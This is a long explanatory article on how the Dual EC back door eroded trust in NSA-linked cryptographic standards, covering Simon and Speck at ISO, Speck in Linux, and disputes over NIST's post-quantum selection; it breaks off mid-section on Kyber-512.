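# Distrust of NSA-backed cryptographic standards after Dual EC

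## Dual EC and the loss of trust in the NSA, 2005 to 2015

The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied Dual EC (the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator), a method of generating random numbers, to standards bodies in the early 2000s. Its design allows for a back door, a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it defeat the encryption. Two Microsoft researchers publicly warned of this in 2007. In 2013, most cryptographers concluded from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that the agency had planned the back door. The standards bodies then withdrew the algorithm, but critics have since cited it as a reason to distrust two later NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, and the encryption that the US government selected to withstand quantum computers.

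### Who sets cryptographic standards

A cryptographic standard is a published specification of an algorithm or protocol, exact enough that products from different companies can exchange encrypted data. It also spares programmers from having to judge a design's security themselves, which few can do. Reading the whole research literature to find the designs that have survived attack takes too long, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) point out in *Dual EC*, so most programmers rely on a standards organisation to do it.

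The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes standards for the government's unclassified computer systems. Vendors who want federal business must pass laboratory tests against these standards, and because they sell the same products abroad, much of the world ends up using NIST's choices. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national bodies send experts to working groups and vote on behalf of their countries. ISO approval also matters for trade. Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, quote a former head of the World Trade Organization, who said that trade agreements presume national rules to be lawful if they follow international standards. A government would therefore find it harder to justify shutting out products that contain an ISO-approved algorithm. The Internet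 Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes internet protocols, including TLS, which protects web pages. It decides by "rough consensus" instead of by vote.

The NSA has two jobs that conflict. It protects US government communications, which requires strong standards, but it also intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and a weakness that nobody else has noticed is extremely useful for that. US law requires NIST to consult the agency, which knows a great deal about cryptography. After the Snowden leaks, NIST commissioned an outside review, the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). In his contribution, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that the agency's advice had improved earlier standards, but that its intelligence work gives it "an undeniable incentive to influence standards" so that it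 can defeat them.

### How the back door works

Encryption needs numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. A computer collects a little physical randomness, and an algorithm called a pseudorandom generator expands it into as many random-looking numbers as programs need. The generator has a secret number, called the state, which changes at every step. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output, including secret keys. Some outputs are public because the server sends random values unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection, and it draws its secret values from the same generator. A secure generator must therefore make it infeasible to compute the state from its output.

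Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation and that one can add together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point P by a whole number s means adding up s copies of P. Computers do this quickly even when s is enormous, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from P and sP. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. Write x(P) for the x-coordinate of P, and take the 256-bit version of the algorithm. Starting from a secret state s₀, the generator computes:

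- the new state, s₁ = x(s₀P);
- the output, r₁ = x(s₁Q), from which it cuts the top 16 bits, leaving 240;
- the next state, s₂ = x(s₁P), and so on.

s₁Q yields the output and s₁P yields the next state. Someone who knows no relation between P and Q can't use s₁Q to find s₁P. But on this curve, there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Whoever chooses the points can know d by picking it at random and setting Q = (1/d)P. Anyone else would have to find d by solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty is what makes elliptic-curve cryptography secure.

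Now suppose that an eavesdropper knows d and sees the output r₁. Sixteen bits are missing, and 16 bits can take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values, so there are at most 65,536 candidates for the full x-coordinate of s₁Q. About half of these belong to no point on the curve. Each of the others belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), which lead to the same result, so the eavesdropper needs only one of them. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, put the number of candidates left at about 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The eavesdropper multiplies each by d. For the correct one, the result is

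d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P,

and the x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the next state. To find out which candidate is correct, the eavesdropper computes the output that each would produce next and compares it with what the generator actually sent. From there on, every number the victim generates is predictable until the system adds fresh randomness that the eavesdropper cannot guess.

The back door depends on the generator discarding only a few bits. Bernstein notes in *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (cr.yp.to blog, 2022) that if 128 bits were missing instead of 16, searching for them would take so much computation that d would be useless.

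### From adoption to withdrawal

By 2003, an ISO working group had drafted a standard on random-number generation without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it. The United States alone objected to the whole document, and it attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with P and Q already fixed. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC. Citing leaked documents, Menn (2017) reported in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* that the NSA had guided the proposal through four ISO meetings and regarded the outcome as a success. NIST followed with its own version in June 2006.

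People inside the process had doubts well before that. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson of the contractor Cygnacom where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that one could also have generated it by a standard public method, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". By 2005 members of the American committee drafting the text knew that whoever picked the points could hold a secret key to the generator.

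In 2006 outside researchers found a separate fault, a measurable bias in the output. Discarding more bits of the output would have fixed the bias and, as people realised later, closed the back door too. The NSA told NIST that no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but the same document advised against doing so and required the NSA's points in any product that sought government certification.

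Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft made the possible back door public at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting one. NIST replied to the press coverage that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm. Most researchers wrongly assumed that nobody would use something so slow and so widely criticised. In *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, Bernstein counts 73 products containing Dual EC that NIST approved between 2008 and 2013, though approval does not show that customers switched it on.

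In September 2013 the *Guardian*, ProPublica and the *New York Times* used the Snowden documents to reveal the NSA's SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project. The programme cost about $250 million a year, and its stated aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using the algorithm. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that programmers around the world built into their products. RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, said instead that the company chose the default because its encryption customers were by then mostly the federal government and its suppliers,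 and Dual EC met their certification requirements. NIST removed the algorithm from its draft standard in April 2014, and ISO also withdrew its endorsement.

It was still unclear whether the attack worked in practice, since real TLS connections reveal only short stretches of random output. Checkoway and colleagues tested it on four widely used TLS libraries. They did not know the NSA's d, so they replaced the standard points with a pair whose d they had chosen, and attacked the connections with a cluster of 16 processors. The attack took about two seconds on the C version of RSA's BSAFE, about an hour on the Java version, and between one and three hours on Microsoft's library. A bug in OpenSSL stopped Dual EC from running. Once the researchers had fixed it, the attack time depended on how much the attacker knew about the extra inputs that OpenSSL mixes in. In BSAFE, they also found a disabled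 implementation of Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that the US Department of Defense had requested and the IETF never standardised. Extended Random makes a server reveal more random output, which could have reduced the computation needed for the attack by a factor of up to 65,536.

### What is proved and what is inferred

Nobody disputes that whoever generated P and Q could have kept d, and Checkoway and colleagues showed that d is enough to read real traffic. NIST has confirmed that the algorithm came from the NSA. The claim that the agency kept d is an inference and may remain one, because the conclusive evidence would be d itself, which outsiders cannot compute. Bernstein, one of the agency's harshest critics, concedes this on the cr.yp.to blog: "We have no way to prove that NSA's P and Q are weak."

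The circumstantial case against the NSA is strong. The agency stopped a contractor from discussing a safer way to generate Q, resisted the change that would have closed the back door, and ran a programme to plant such weaknesses. Felten, after reviewing the record for NIST, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, who sat on the same panel, thought NIST's account of events showed no clear signs of a deliberate attempt to weaken the algorithm, but he was judging the drafting process and treated the Snowden allegations as unconfirmed.

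The NSA has given little explanation of Dual EC. According to Kelsey, the agency told the drafters that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for certification. Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, said in May 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and had expected nobody else to use anything so ugly and slow. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report that the NSA paid RSA to make it the default. George also said that no one had shown the attack working in real life, although Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results a month earlier. When Menn asked about Dual EC in 2017, the agency declined to discuss it.

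A back door meant for one agency also endangers everyone else. The network-equipment maker Juniper had put its own value of the Dual EC constant Q into its routers, and an intruder changed the code to replace it with another. A reviewer could not have told from the new Q whether someone held the matching key.

### NIST's attempt at repair

NIST's director asked for the outside review in February 2014, and seven experts, including Felten and Lipner, each wrote a report. NIST's staff acknowledged to them that the institute had no experts in elliptic curves at the time of Dual EC, so it deferred to the NSA, which did. One staff member said that NIST had asked whether it thought Dual EC had a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether a standard ought to contain an algorithm that could have one. Felten concluded that NIST had acted in good faith. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called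 NIST negligent and said that the panel had seen too few original documents to decide whether NIST had also been complicit.

In July 2014 the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions openly and use public competitions where it could. The committee wrote that NIST could still seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. It also urged NIST's managers to review the duty to consult the NSA and to ask for changes wherever that duty hindered good standards.

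*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) describes the changes NIST was making. NSA staff who helped write a document would be listed as authors, not just in the acknowledgements as they had been in the Dual EC standard. NIST would publish every comment it received and respond publicly. Any algorithm from the NSA would need public analysis before NIST considered it, and NIST would encourage the agency to take new designs, such as Simon and Speck, to conferences and other standards organisations first. Kelsey wrote that the changes might help, but "mostly they're not enough" to prevent another Dual EC unless NIST also gained more expertise of its own and changed its culture. The new procedures can reveal the NSA's part in a standard, but not what the agency knows and has withheld. NIST finalised them in March 2016.

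### Does the agency's involvement taint any standard?

Many critics concluded from the affair that no standard deserves trust if the NSA was involved in it. Felten came close to this view when he recommended that outsiders be able to conclude that the agency had no opportunity to undermine any NIST standard. Two older algorithms are test cases for this view.

The first is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which NIST's predecessor adopted in the 1970s. DES is a block cipher, an algorithm that encrypts fixed-size blocks of data under a secret key. IBM designed it with help from the NSA. A partly released internal NSA history records officials asking whether a public standard could be "secure enough to protect against everything but a massive brute force attack" and still leave the agency a way to attack it. According to the same history, the NSA pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits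 to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so going from 64 bits to 56 made it 256 times easier to try them all. In 1979 the agency's director called the charge that it had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for $250,000 that found a DES key in a few days.

The other change to DES strengthened it. The cipher scrambles data with small lookup tables called S-boxes, and the designers altered these without explanation, which led people to suspect a second weakness. Years later, academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method that tracks how differences between two messages spread through a cipher, and found that the new S-boxes resisted it. By Lipner's account, the old ones would have left the cipher weaker than its 56-bit key suggests.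 Felten credits the NSA with the improvement. The agency therefore both strengthened and weakened DES, and the two changes may have served one purpose. The better S-boxes blocked shortcut attacks, while the short key let anyone who could afford the hardware search for it by trying every possibility. DES is therefore poor evidence of the agency's good will, though it does show that an unexplained change from the NSA need not be sabotage. The real weakness, the short key, was also publicly known. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman were circulating a design for a key-search machine, with cost estimates, before DES became a standard.

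SHA-2, which NIST published in 2002, is harder for the critics to explain, because the NSA designed it and few cryptographers object to it. It is a family of hash functions, algorithms that reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and it is designed so that nobody can feasibly make two files with the same fingerprint. Preneel complained in 2014 that the public had received no information about its design criteria or security margin, yet web certificates, software updates and Bitcoin all depend on it. One reason for the lack of objections is that SHA-2 has no equivalent of the points P and Q. Its constants come from the square and cube roots of the first prime numbers, so anyone can recompute them. Researchers have also been publicly attacking SHA-2 for more than two decades without a practical break.

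Neither defence fully covers the elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures, which the NSA generated from unexplained starting values. Felten observed that if the agency knew of a rare class of weak curves, it could have tried starting values until one produced a weak curve. There is no evidence that it did, and Preneel reported that most experts believe the curves are sound, but both he and Felten asked NIST to produce new ones in public. In practice, cryptographers have not rejected designs merely because the NSA was involved. They have put more weight on how much room a design leaves for a hidden weakness and how long outsiders have had to look for one. But SHA-2 and the curves were already in wide use before the Snowden leaks, and keeping them was easier than replacing them. Their continued use is therefore weak evidence that a new NSA design could win acceptance after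 2013.

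## The rejection of Simon and Speck at ISO, 2013 to 2018

Simon and Speck are two families of block ciphers that the NSA published in June 2013, the same month newspapers printed the first Snowden documents. The agency designed them for devices with very little computing power, such as sensors and radio tags. In 2014 the United States proposed them for an ISO standard on lightweight cryptography. Experts from several countries objected, and in April 2018, after three ballots, the working group cancelled the project.

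### Two ciphers without a design rationale

Most systems encrypt data with AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which takes up a lot of room on the smallest chips. In *The Simon and Speck Families of Lightweight Block Ciphers* (2013), Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, all NSA researchers, presented Simon, which they tuned for hardware, and Speck, which they tuned for software. The smallest AES circuit they knew of needed 2,400 gate equivalents, a measure of chip area. A version of Simon with the same block and key size needed 1,317, but ran at less than half the speed. Each family has ten variants, with blocks of 32 to 128 bits and keys of 64 to 256 bits. Variants are named for their block and key sizes, so Simon128/256 encrypts 128-bit blocks under a 256-bit key.

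Both ciphers repeat a very simple round. Simon splits the block into two halves, x and y, and each round replaces them with:

- new x = y ⊕ (S¹x & S⁸x) ⊕ S²x ⊕ k
- new y = x

Here k is the part of the key used in that round, Sʲ rotates the bits of x by j places, and ⊕ and & are the bitwise operations XOR and AND. Speck uses addition, rotation and XOR. One round scrambles very little, so security depends on having enough rounds. Depending on the variant, Simon has 32 to 72 and Speck has 22 to 34. Every extra round takes time and energy. Beaulieu and colleagues called their approach "aggressive" and said they had left a tighter security margin than usual. A cipher's security margin is the share of its rounds beyond the most that known attacks can break.

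Such a design has no obvious place for a back door like the one in Dual EC. Ashur and Luykx quote a retort to the suspicion: "Where are we going to install a backdoor, in the AND or the XOR?" They also note that a back door in a block cipher would imply a form of public-key encryption, which would be hard to hide in a few bit operations. A more plausible worry was that the NSA knew of an attack that academics had not yet found, as it had known of differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s.

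Designers of a new cipher normally publish a design rationale explaining why they chose each part and which attacks they tried. This saves other cryptanalysts from repeating failed attacks and gives them an expected level of security to judge new attacks against. The NSA published no such account of Simon and Speck's security. Academics began attacking the ciphers anyway, and *Differential Cryptanalysis of Round-Reduced Simon and Speck*, by Abed, List and colleagues, soon described attacks on slightly more than half the rounds.

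### From Mexico City to Wuhan

An ISO proposal starts with a study period, in which experts comment on whether a standard needs the algorithm and whether it is secure. The experts then revise working drafts until they agree the text is ready for a vote by national bodies. The rules call for consensus, meaning that no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds majority may be enough. Many national bodies lack the expertise to judge a cipher, and they abstain or approve by default.

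The meetings were closed, and the fullest public account comes from Ashur and Luykx, who attended as experts and opposed the proposal. Their talk *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (2018) celebrated the outcome, and Ashur, who represented Belgium, said he had worked toward it for a year and a half. However, their vote counts are consistent with the report by Menn, who interviewed a dozen current and former delegates.

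The working group opened a study period at Mexico City in October 2014. Four national bodies had responded by the next meeting, at Kuching in Malaysia in April 2015. The United States and Russia supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway objected. Two of the designers, Doug Shors and Louis Wingers, were running the study period and later became the project's editors, responsible for resolving objections to their own work. At Kuching, the working group extended the study period by six months. The new call for comments no longer included the question of whether ISO should standardise the ciphers.

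At Jaipur in October 2015, about half of the experts who had commented said nobody yet understood the ciphers' security well enough and asked for more information, preferably a design rationale. Wingers replied that providing one was not the designers' job. The discussion then turned to Dual EC. Debby Wallner, the head of the American delegation, had also worked on its standardisation. According to Ashur and Luykx, she called it the "elephant in the room" and said the NSA had apologised and it was time to move on. They reproduce this exchange from memory because it was not in the meeting summary. Wallner also asked for a vote by country. ISO's rules did not provide for one, and the national bodies had to ratify the result afterwards.

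Opposition continued in Tampa in April 2016. Many experts wrote that they did not trust the ciphers' security, and the editors answered that the decision to include them "has already been made". In a straw poll, 16 experts preferred another working draft, 8 wanted to go straight to a ballot and 8 abstained. In the next draft, the editors asked only about block sizes and new attacks. In Abu Dhabi that October, they removed the variants with 48-bit blocks and declared a consensus.

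Small blocks are a problem even in a good cipher. With an n-bit block, encrypted blocks start to repeat by chance after about 2^(n/2) blocks under one key, and in common uses each repeat reveals something about the data. Repeats start after about 100 megabytes with 48-bit blocks and about 34 gigabytes with 64-bit blocks. In 2016 researchers used this weakness against web traffic in an attack called Sweet32, which influenced several national votes.

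In the first ballot, which closed in February 2017, 15 national bodies approved the draft, 8 disapproved and 26 abstained. Leaving out abstentions, 65.2% were in favour, just short of two-thirds. At Hamilton, New Zealand, that April, the editors gave way by removing every variant with blocks smaller than 128 bits and supplying a document on the ciphers' design.

The ciphers passed the threshold on the second ballot, 15 to 7 (68.2%), because one fewer country voted against them. They had gained no supporters. When the group met in Berlin in October 2017, the editors told objecting countries that they would provide no further design rationale. They also refused to say whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of others. The group concluded that sustained opposition remained despite the vote, and called a third ballot.

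That ballot went 14 to 8 in favor, or 63.6%. The editors joined the April 2018 meeting in Wuhan by Skype and asked for a fourth ballot. The 16 countries in the room instead voted on whether to continue the project. Eight voted to cancel it, four voted for another ballot and four abstained. The parent committee later ratified the cancellation.

In August 2018 the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* pointed out that a solid majority had supported the ciphers in all three ballots, and said that they had fallen short of an "effective 75%" requirement. The working group's explanation for the cancellation put the requirement at 66%. The ciphers met the 66% threshold once and never reached 75%.

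### The dispute over the security margin

The designers' document became public in June 2017 as *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2017). They stated that after four years of academic attacks the ciphers kept a security margin averaging about 30%, and always over 25%. They did not explain how they had chosen the number of rounds, and most of the security analysis cited other people's work. In a passage on how constants added in each round block rotational attacks, they cited a paper Ashur had co-written, but that paper showed how to build such attacks despite the constants, using Speck as its example.

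ISO experts tried to work out the margins from statements scattered through the document. An attacker looks for a statistical pattern that survives many rounds, such as a particular difference between two messages. Any single path that the pattern can take becomes less likely with every round. Once its probability falls below 1 in 2ⁿ for an n-bit block, there are not enough possible messages to detect it. The designers put that point at 12 rounds for Simon with 32-bit blocks and 37 rounds with 128-bit blocks. But several paths can lead to the same result, and their probabilities add up. The designers wrote that this might "very conservatively" extend the detectable patterns by 50%. An attacker can usually also break one more round at each end. For two of the variants, the sum is:

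- Simon32/64: 12 × 1.5 + 2 = 20 of 32 rounds, which leaves a margin of 37.5%;
- Simon128/128: 37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 of 68 rounds, which leaves 15.4%.

Every Simon variant except the smallest was below 30%, and several were far below the promised 25%. A similar calculation for Speck put every variant at 18.2% or lower. By then the draft included only the versions with 128-bit blocks, so the low figure for Simon128/128 mattered most.

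The designers replied that the critics had misread an upper bound as an estimate. In Berlin, by Ashur and Luykx's account, they said that any native English speaker would have understood, and refused to elaborate for those in the room who were not. In a revision of February 2018 they apologised for the lack of clarity and changed 50% to 25%. That makes a large difference:

- Simon32/64: 12 × 1.25 + 2 = 17 of 32 rounds, a margin of 46.9%;
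- Simon128/128: 37 × 1.25 + 2 = 48.25 of 68 rounds, a margin of 29.0%.

With the new figure, all ten Simon variants exceed 25%. For the change, the designers cited published research and internal analysis that they did not release. Ashur and Luykx distrusted the correction. They quote a private message in which the designers told an ISO expert that a detectable pattern probably existed at 18 rounds, though it was "not a slam dunk". For the smallest Simon, 18 rounds is exactly 50% more than 12.

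The designers' claimed margin of at least 25% was based on published academic attacks, whereas the critics were estimating how far attacks might eventually reach. By the designers' measure, the claim held for the largest version of Speck, Speck128/256. In May 2018 the Google engineer Eric Biggers (2018) wrote that the best known attack on it reached 25 of 34 rounds, which left a margin of 26.5%. Even that attack needed about 2²⁵³ steps, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for trying every key.

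By 2021 cryptanalysts had found better ways to add up many paths at once and used them to attack 45 of the 54 rounds of Simon96/144, which cut its security margin to 16.7%. The limit for that variant is 45.5 rounds by the critics' method and 38.25 by the designers' revised figure. ISO had already dropped the variant, and the attack did not reach the full cipher, but it shows that the critics had reason to ask where the 25% came from.

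### Distrust and technical doubt

Several delegates openly said that they did not trust the NSA. "I don't trust the designers," the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Menn, because many people at the agency "think their job is to subvert standards". After the Jaipur meeting, the German delegate Christian Wenzel-Benner wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were very concerned. He asked how companies and citizens could be expected to use ISO algorithms from a source that had recently compromised ISO standards.

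Some delegates supported the ciphers despite this distrust. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, did so because nobody had broken them, even though he thought that trust in the American participants was "now non-existent". Every ballot took place after the Snowden leaks, and at least 14 countries voted in favour each time. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and critic of the NSA, wrote in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (Schneier, 2018) that he doubted the ciphers contained back doors.

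Other objections would have applied to any designer, including that the ciphers might not be needed. Curtis Dukes, who had recently left his post as head of the NSA's defensive division, told Menn that his unit had not developed them and that there were "probably some legitimate questions" about the need. The NSA's own guidance, *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs* (2016), advised using AES with a 256-bit key wherever a device could run it, and Simon or Speck only where it could not. ISO's lightweight standard also already contained two block ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA. The NSA told Menn that it wanted companies selling to the US government to build Simon and Speck into their products, which was more likely if ISO had approved them.

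The working group gave a technical reason for cancelling. It found the designs "not properly motivated" and their security "not sufficiently understood", and noted that the designers had refused to disclose more. It also said that the stalemate was hurting ISO's reputation and affecting other projects. It added that the cancellation was "not a statement about the security or the quality of the algorithms".

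The distrust and the technical objections are hard to separate, because outsiders can test a cipher only against the attacks they know, and the NSA might know others. A full design rationale would have reduced this disadvantage. After Dual EC, fewer experts were willing to proceed without one, although the NSA's SHA-2 had become a worldwide standard with no public account of its design criteria. Ashur and Luykx insisted that the rejection was not about politics. In their 2018 talk, they also argued that it did not matter whether a back door existed, because there was so much doubt about the ciphers that including them would undermine ISO's reputation.

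The NSA made the doubt worse by the way it answered. In its August 2018 paper, it said it was "not aware of any cryptanalytic technique" that would let it or anyone else exploit either cipher. That nearly answered the second question its editors had refused to answer in Berlin ten months earlier. It might not have persuaded Dunkelman, but the third ballot was close enough for one country's change of mind to matter, since a single switch from no to yes would have made it 15 to 7. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the agency, defended the designs in the trade magazine Computer Business Review as "good block ciphers with solid security", and said that NSA and academic researchers had studied them for years.

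The critics had to explain why they seemed to accept ciphers from Russia and China, whose governments also spy. Ashur replied on Twitter, in comments reprinted by Computer Business Review, that the Russians and Chinese were "much more cooperative in addressing concerns". He said the NSA had refused to justify choices such as the three matrices that generate Simon's round constants, and had attacked some experts, including him, as incompetent. This is one opponent's account. He also said that spy agencies have no place in civilian standardisation, a principle that would exclude even cooperative ones. Russian proposals also drew scrutiny. Dunkelman's lecture on failures in standardisation, *A Lightweight Talk on Cryptographic Standardization at ISO*, discussed the efforts to standardise both Russia's GOST cipher and the NSA's Simon and Speck.

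### What ISO did and did not reject

Many people learned of the dispute from Menn's Reuters report of September 2017, which described a compromise. The NSA had dropped the weaker versions of the ciphers, and the strongest had just passed the second ballot by a single vote. Some took the report for the end of the matter. Schneier (2017), in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms*, wrote that ISO had decided against both ciphers. A blog at the Berlin business school ESMT complained that headlines about the agency backing down were misleading, because the NSA was getting two ciphers into a standard despite its record. Both readings were premature, since the project was still open and the working group cancelled it seven months later.

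In the same year that ISO refused Simon and Speck a place in its general standard for lightweight encryption, it accepted them for one particular use. In November 2018 it published two standards, ISO/IEC 29167-21 and 29167-22, for using the ciphers in radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology of the tags that track goods in warehouses. The NSA announced the standards in its *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* (2019). A different ISO subcommittee, which deals with automatic identification, handles RFID and had been working on the proposal since at least 2016.

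### Speck in Linux and Android

Google had meanwhile planned to use Speck on cheap Android phones. AES was too slow to encrypt everything stored on these phones because their processors had no special instructions for it, so many had no storage encryption. Biggers and his colleagues added Speck to the Linux kernel, on which Android runs. In April 2018, days after the Wuhan vote, the developer Jason Donenfeld proposed deleting it before anyone "starts using it by accident". He gave ISO's decision as the reason in his patch, *crypto: remove Speck* (Donenfeld, 2018), but the kernel's maintainers rejected the patch. In May they accepted another patch from Biggers that let Linux encrypt files with Speck. Biggers counted the more than 70 papers analysing the cipher as a point in its favour.

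Google changed its mind that summer. In August Donenfeld again proposed removing Speck from Linux, arguing that nobody used it and its sponsors no longer wanted it, and this time Biggers agreed. Tom's Hardware's *NSA-Designed Speck Algorithm to Be Removed From Linux 4.20* reported the coming removal. Biggers said that Google still knew of no back door in Speck and no weakness that would matter in practice.

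The Linux case is better evidence than the ISO vote that distrust alone can get a design rejected, because the engineers who withdrew Speck still thought it was secure. *Adiantum* (2019), a news item on the Linux site LWN, attributes Google's decision to withdraw Speck to opposition over the cipher's NSA origins. Google developed a replacement, also called Adiantum, from the public cipher ChaCha, and the kernel's maintainers merged it for Linux 5.0.

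## Bernstein's case against NIST's post-quantum selection, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 NIST opened a public competition for encryption and digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. The NSA entered no design, so NIST did not have to decide whether to accept an NSA algorithm, as ISO had with Simon and Speck. But the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein suspects the NSA of influencing the judges. He accuses NIST of hiding how much the NSA contributed and of miscalculating the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version of the encryption method it chose.

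### The competition and its critic

A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that the internet relied on in 2016, and an eavesdropper can record traffic and decrypt it once such a computer exists. NIST accepted 69 entries to its post-quantum selection process in 2017, published them and invited everyone to attack them. It cut the field to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020. On 5 July 2022, NIST chose Kyber for agreeing on secret keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. It kept four other encryption methods for further study, and researchers broke one of them, SIKE, the same month. In 2025, NIST picked HQC, another of the four, as a backup to Kyber.

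Bernstein, a professor at the University of Illinois Chicago, coined the term "post-quantum cryptography" in 2003. He also designed ChaCha, the cipher Google used to build Adiantum. He had a personal stake in the competition. He co-designed NTRU Prime, which competed with Kyber and lost, and Classic McEliece, which NIST studied further but did not select. He also co-designed one of the winners, SPHINCS+, but it is a signature scheme and did not compete with Kyber. He says he gives his work away and earns no royalties. John Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, complained that Bernstein should have disclosed his rival entries at the top of his long blog post against Kyber-512. Bernstein does identify himself there as an NTRU Prime submitter, but only well into the post.

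### The fight over the records

In its call for entries, NIST promised an analysis "open and transparent to the public". In September 2020 it acknowledged receiving feedback from the NSA. It said that the feedback had changed none of its decisions, that no one from outside NIST was allowed into its decision-making meetings, and that it relied on publicly available information. In October 2021 NIST's Matthew Scholl said, "We operate transparently. We've shown all our work."

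Bernstein did not believe this. In June 2021 he had asked under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for all communications between NIST and the NSA about the competition, and had received nothing. In March 2022 he asked for the project's full records and the records of any meeting between the two agencies that mentioned the word "quantum". NIST replied twice that the request was too broad. It pointed out that the word "quantum" would also bring in its work on atomic clocks and ion traps.

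On 5 August 2022 Bernstein sued in the federal court in Washington. By his count, he had received no records since his March request (Bernstein, 2022). The first arrived that September. In January 2023 he requested newer records, and NIST later found that request in its junk mail folder. He published the correspondence in *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (Bernstein, 2023), where he also complained that the documents released so far included none of NIST's communications with the NSA. On 3 October 2023 he announced a second lawsuit, over the newer records (Bernstein, 2023), and the government began releasing them in July 2024. By late November 2025 he had received records in both cases. Both lawsuits concern access to documents, so neither can settle whether NIST chose well.

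### What the records contain

Bernstein posted a selection of the records in April 2025 as *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*. It includes a 2016 list of the people behind pqc@nist.gov, the address of what NIST publicly called its Post Quantum Cryptography Team. Bernstein counts ten NSA employees on the list, more than from NIST. Other records from 2016 mention a planned visit by Scott Simon of the NSA on 12 January and a meeting with "the NSA PQC folks" on 26 January. NIST also had contacts with the NSA's British partner agency that year. Dustin Moody of NIST wrote that he "appreciated the feedback" from NIST's "NSA friends".

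Bernstein heads the list with the claim that NIST's team "was mostly NSA". That fits the team's membership in 2016, but the submissions did not arrive until late 2017, and not everyone on the list necessarily judged them. The list is therefore compatible with NIST's statement that it made the decisions alone. It is much harder to reconcile with NIST's claim to have shown all its work, especially since NIST had promised after Dual EC to disclose the NSA's part in its standards.

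In February 2018 the NSA sent NIST a document that described lattices, the mathematics behind Kyber, as "well-studied cryptographic primitives". Bernstein presents this as secret promotion of lattice designs. But several of Kyber's rivals also used lattices, including his own NTRU Prime, so the praise did not favour Kyber over them.

The other, more specific record concerns NewHope, a close relative of Kyber that NIST eliminated in 2020. NIST wrote in its report that "in a technical sense" NewHope's security was never better than Kyber's. The records contain nearly the same sentence in text that Morgan Stern of the NSA had supplied. Bernstein considers the argument mathematically wrong and says that NIST barely checked it. NIST had described the NSA's part as a review of the report that led to "minor editorial feedback", which is a poor description of supplying an argument for eliminating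 a candidate. However, NIST also eliminated NewHope because it lacked a version of intermediate strength, and it is unclear whether Stern's sentence affected the outcome.

Bernstein also cites an internal NIST account of its response to the Snowden leaks, which mentions managing "PR and Reputational issues". He puts it under the heading "NIST's goal is not security", but the same passage also lists two real reforms, publishing the related work openly and renegotiating NIST's arrangements with the NSA.

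None of the passages Bernstein selected shows that the NSA asked for a weaker algorithm, knew of or planted a flaw in Kyber, or recommended Kyber over NTRU, an older lattice design that was one of Kyber's main rivals in the final round.

### How strong is Kyber-512?

A Kyber public key consists of a table of numbers A and a list b = As + e, where s is the secret and e is a list of small random errors. The errors prevent anyone from finding s by ordinary algebra, so the best known attacks search for an unusually short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The usual method, sieving, stores an enormous number of lattice vectors in memory and repeatedly combines pairs to get shorter ones.

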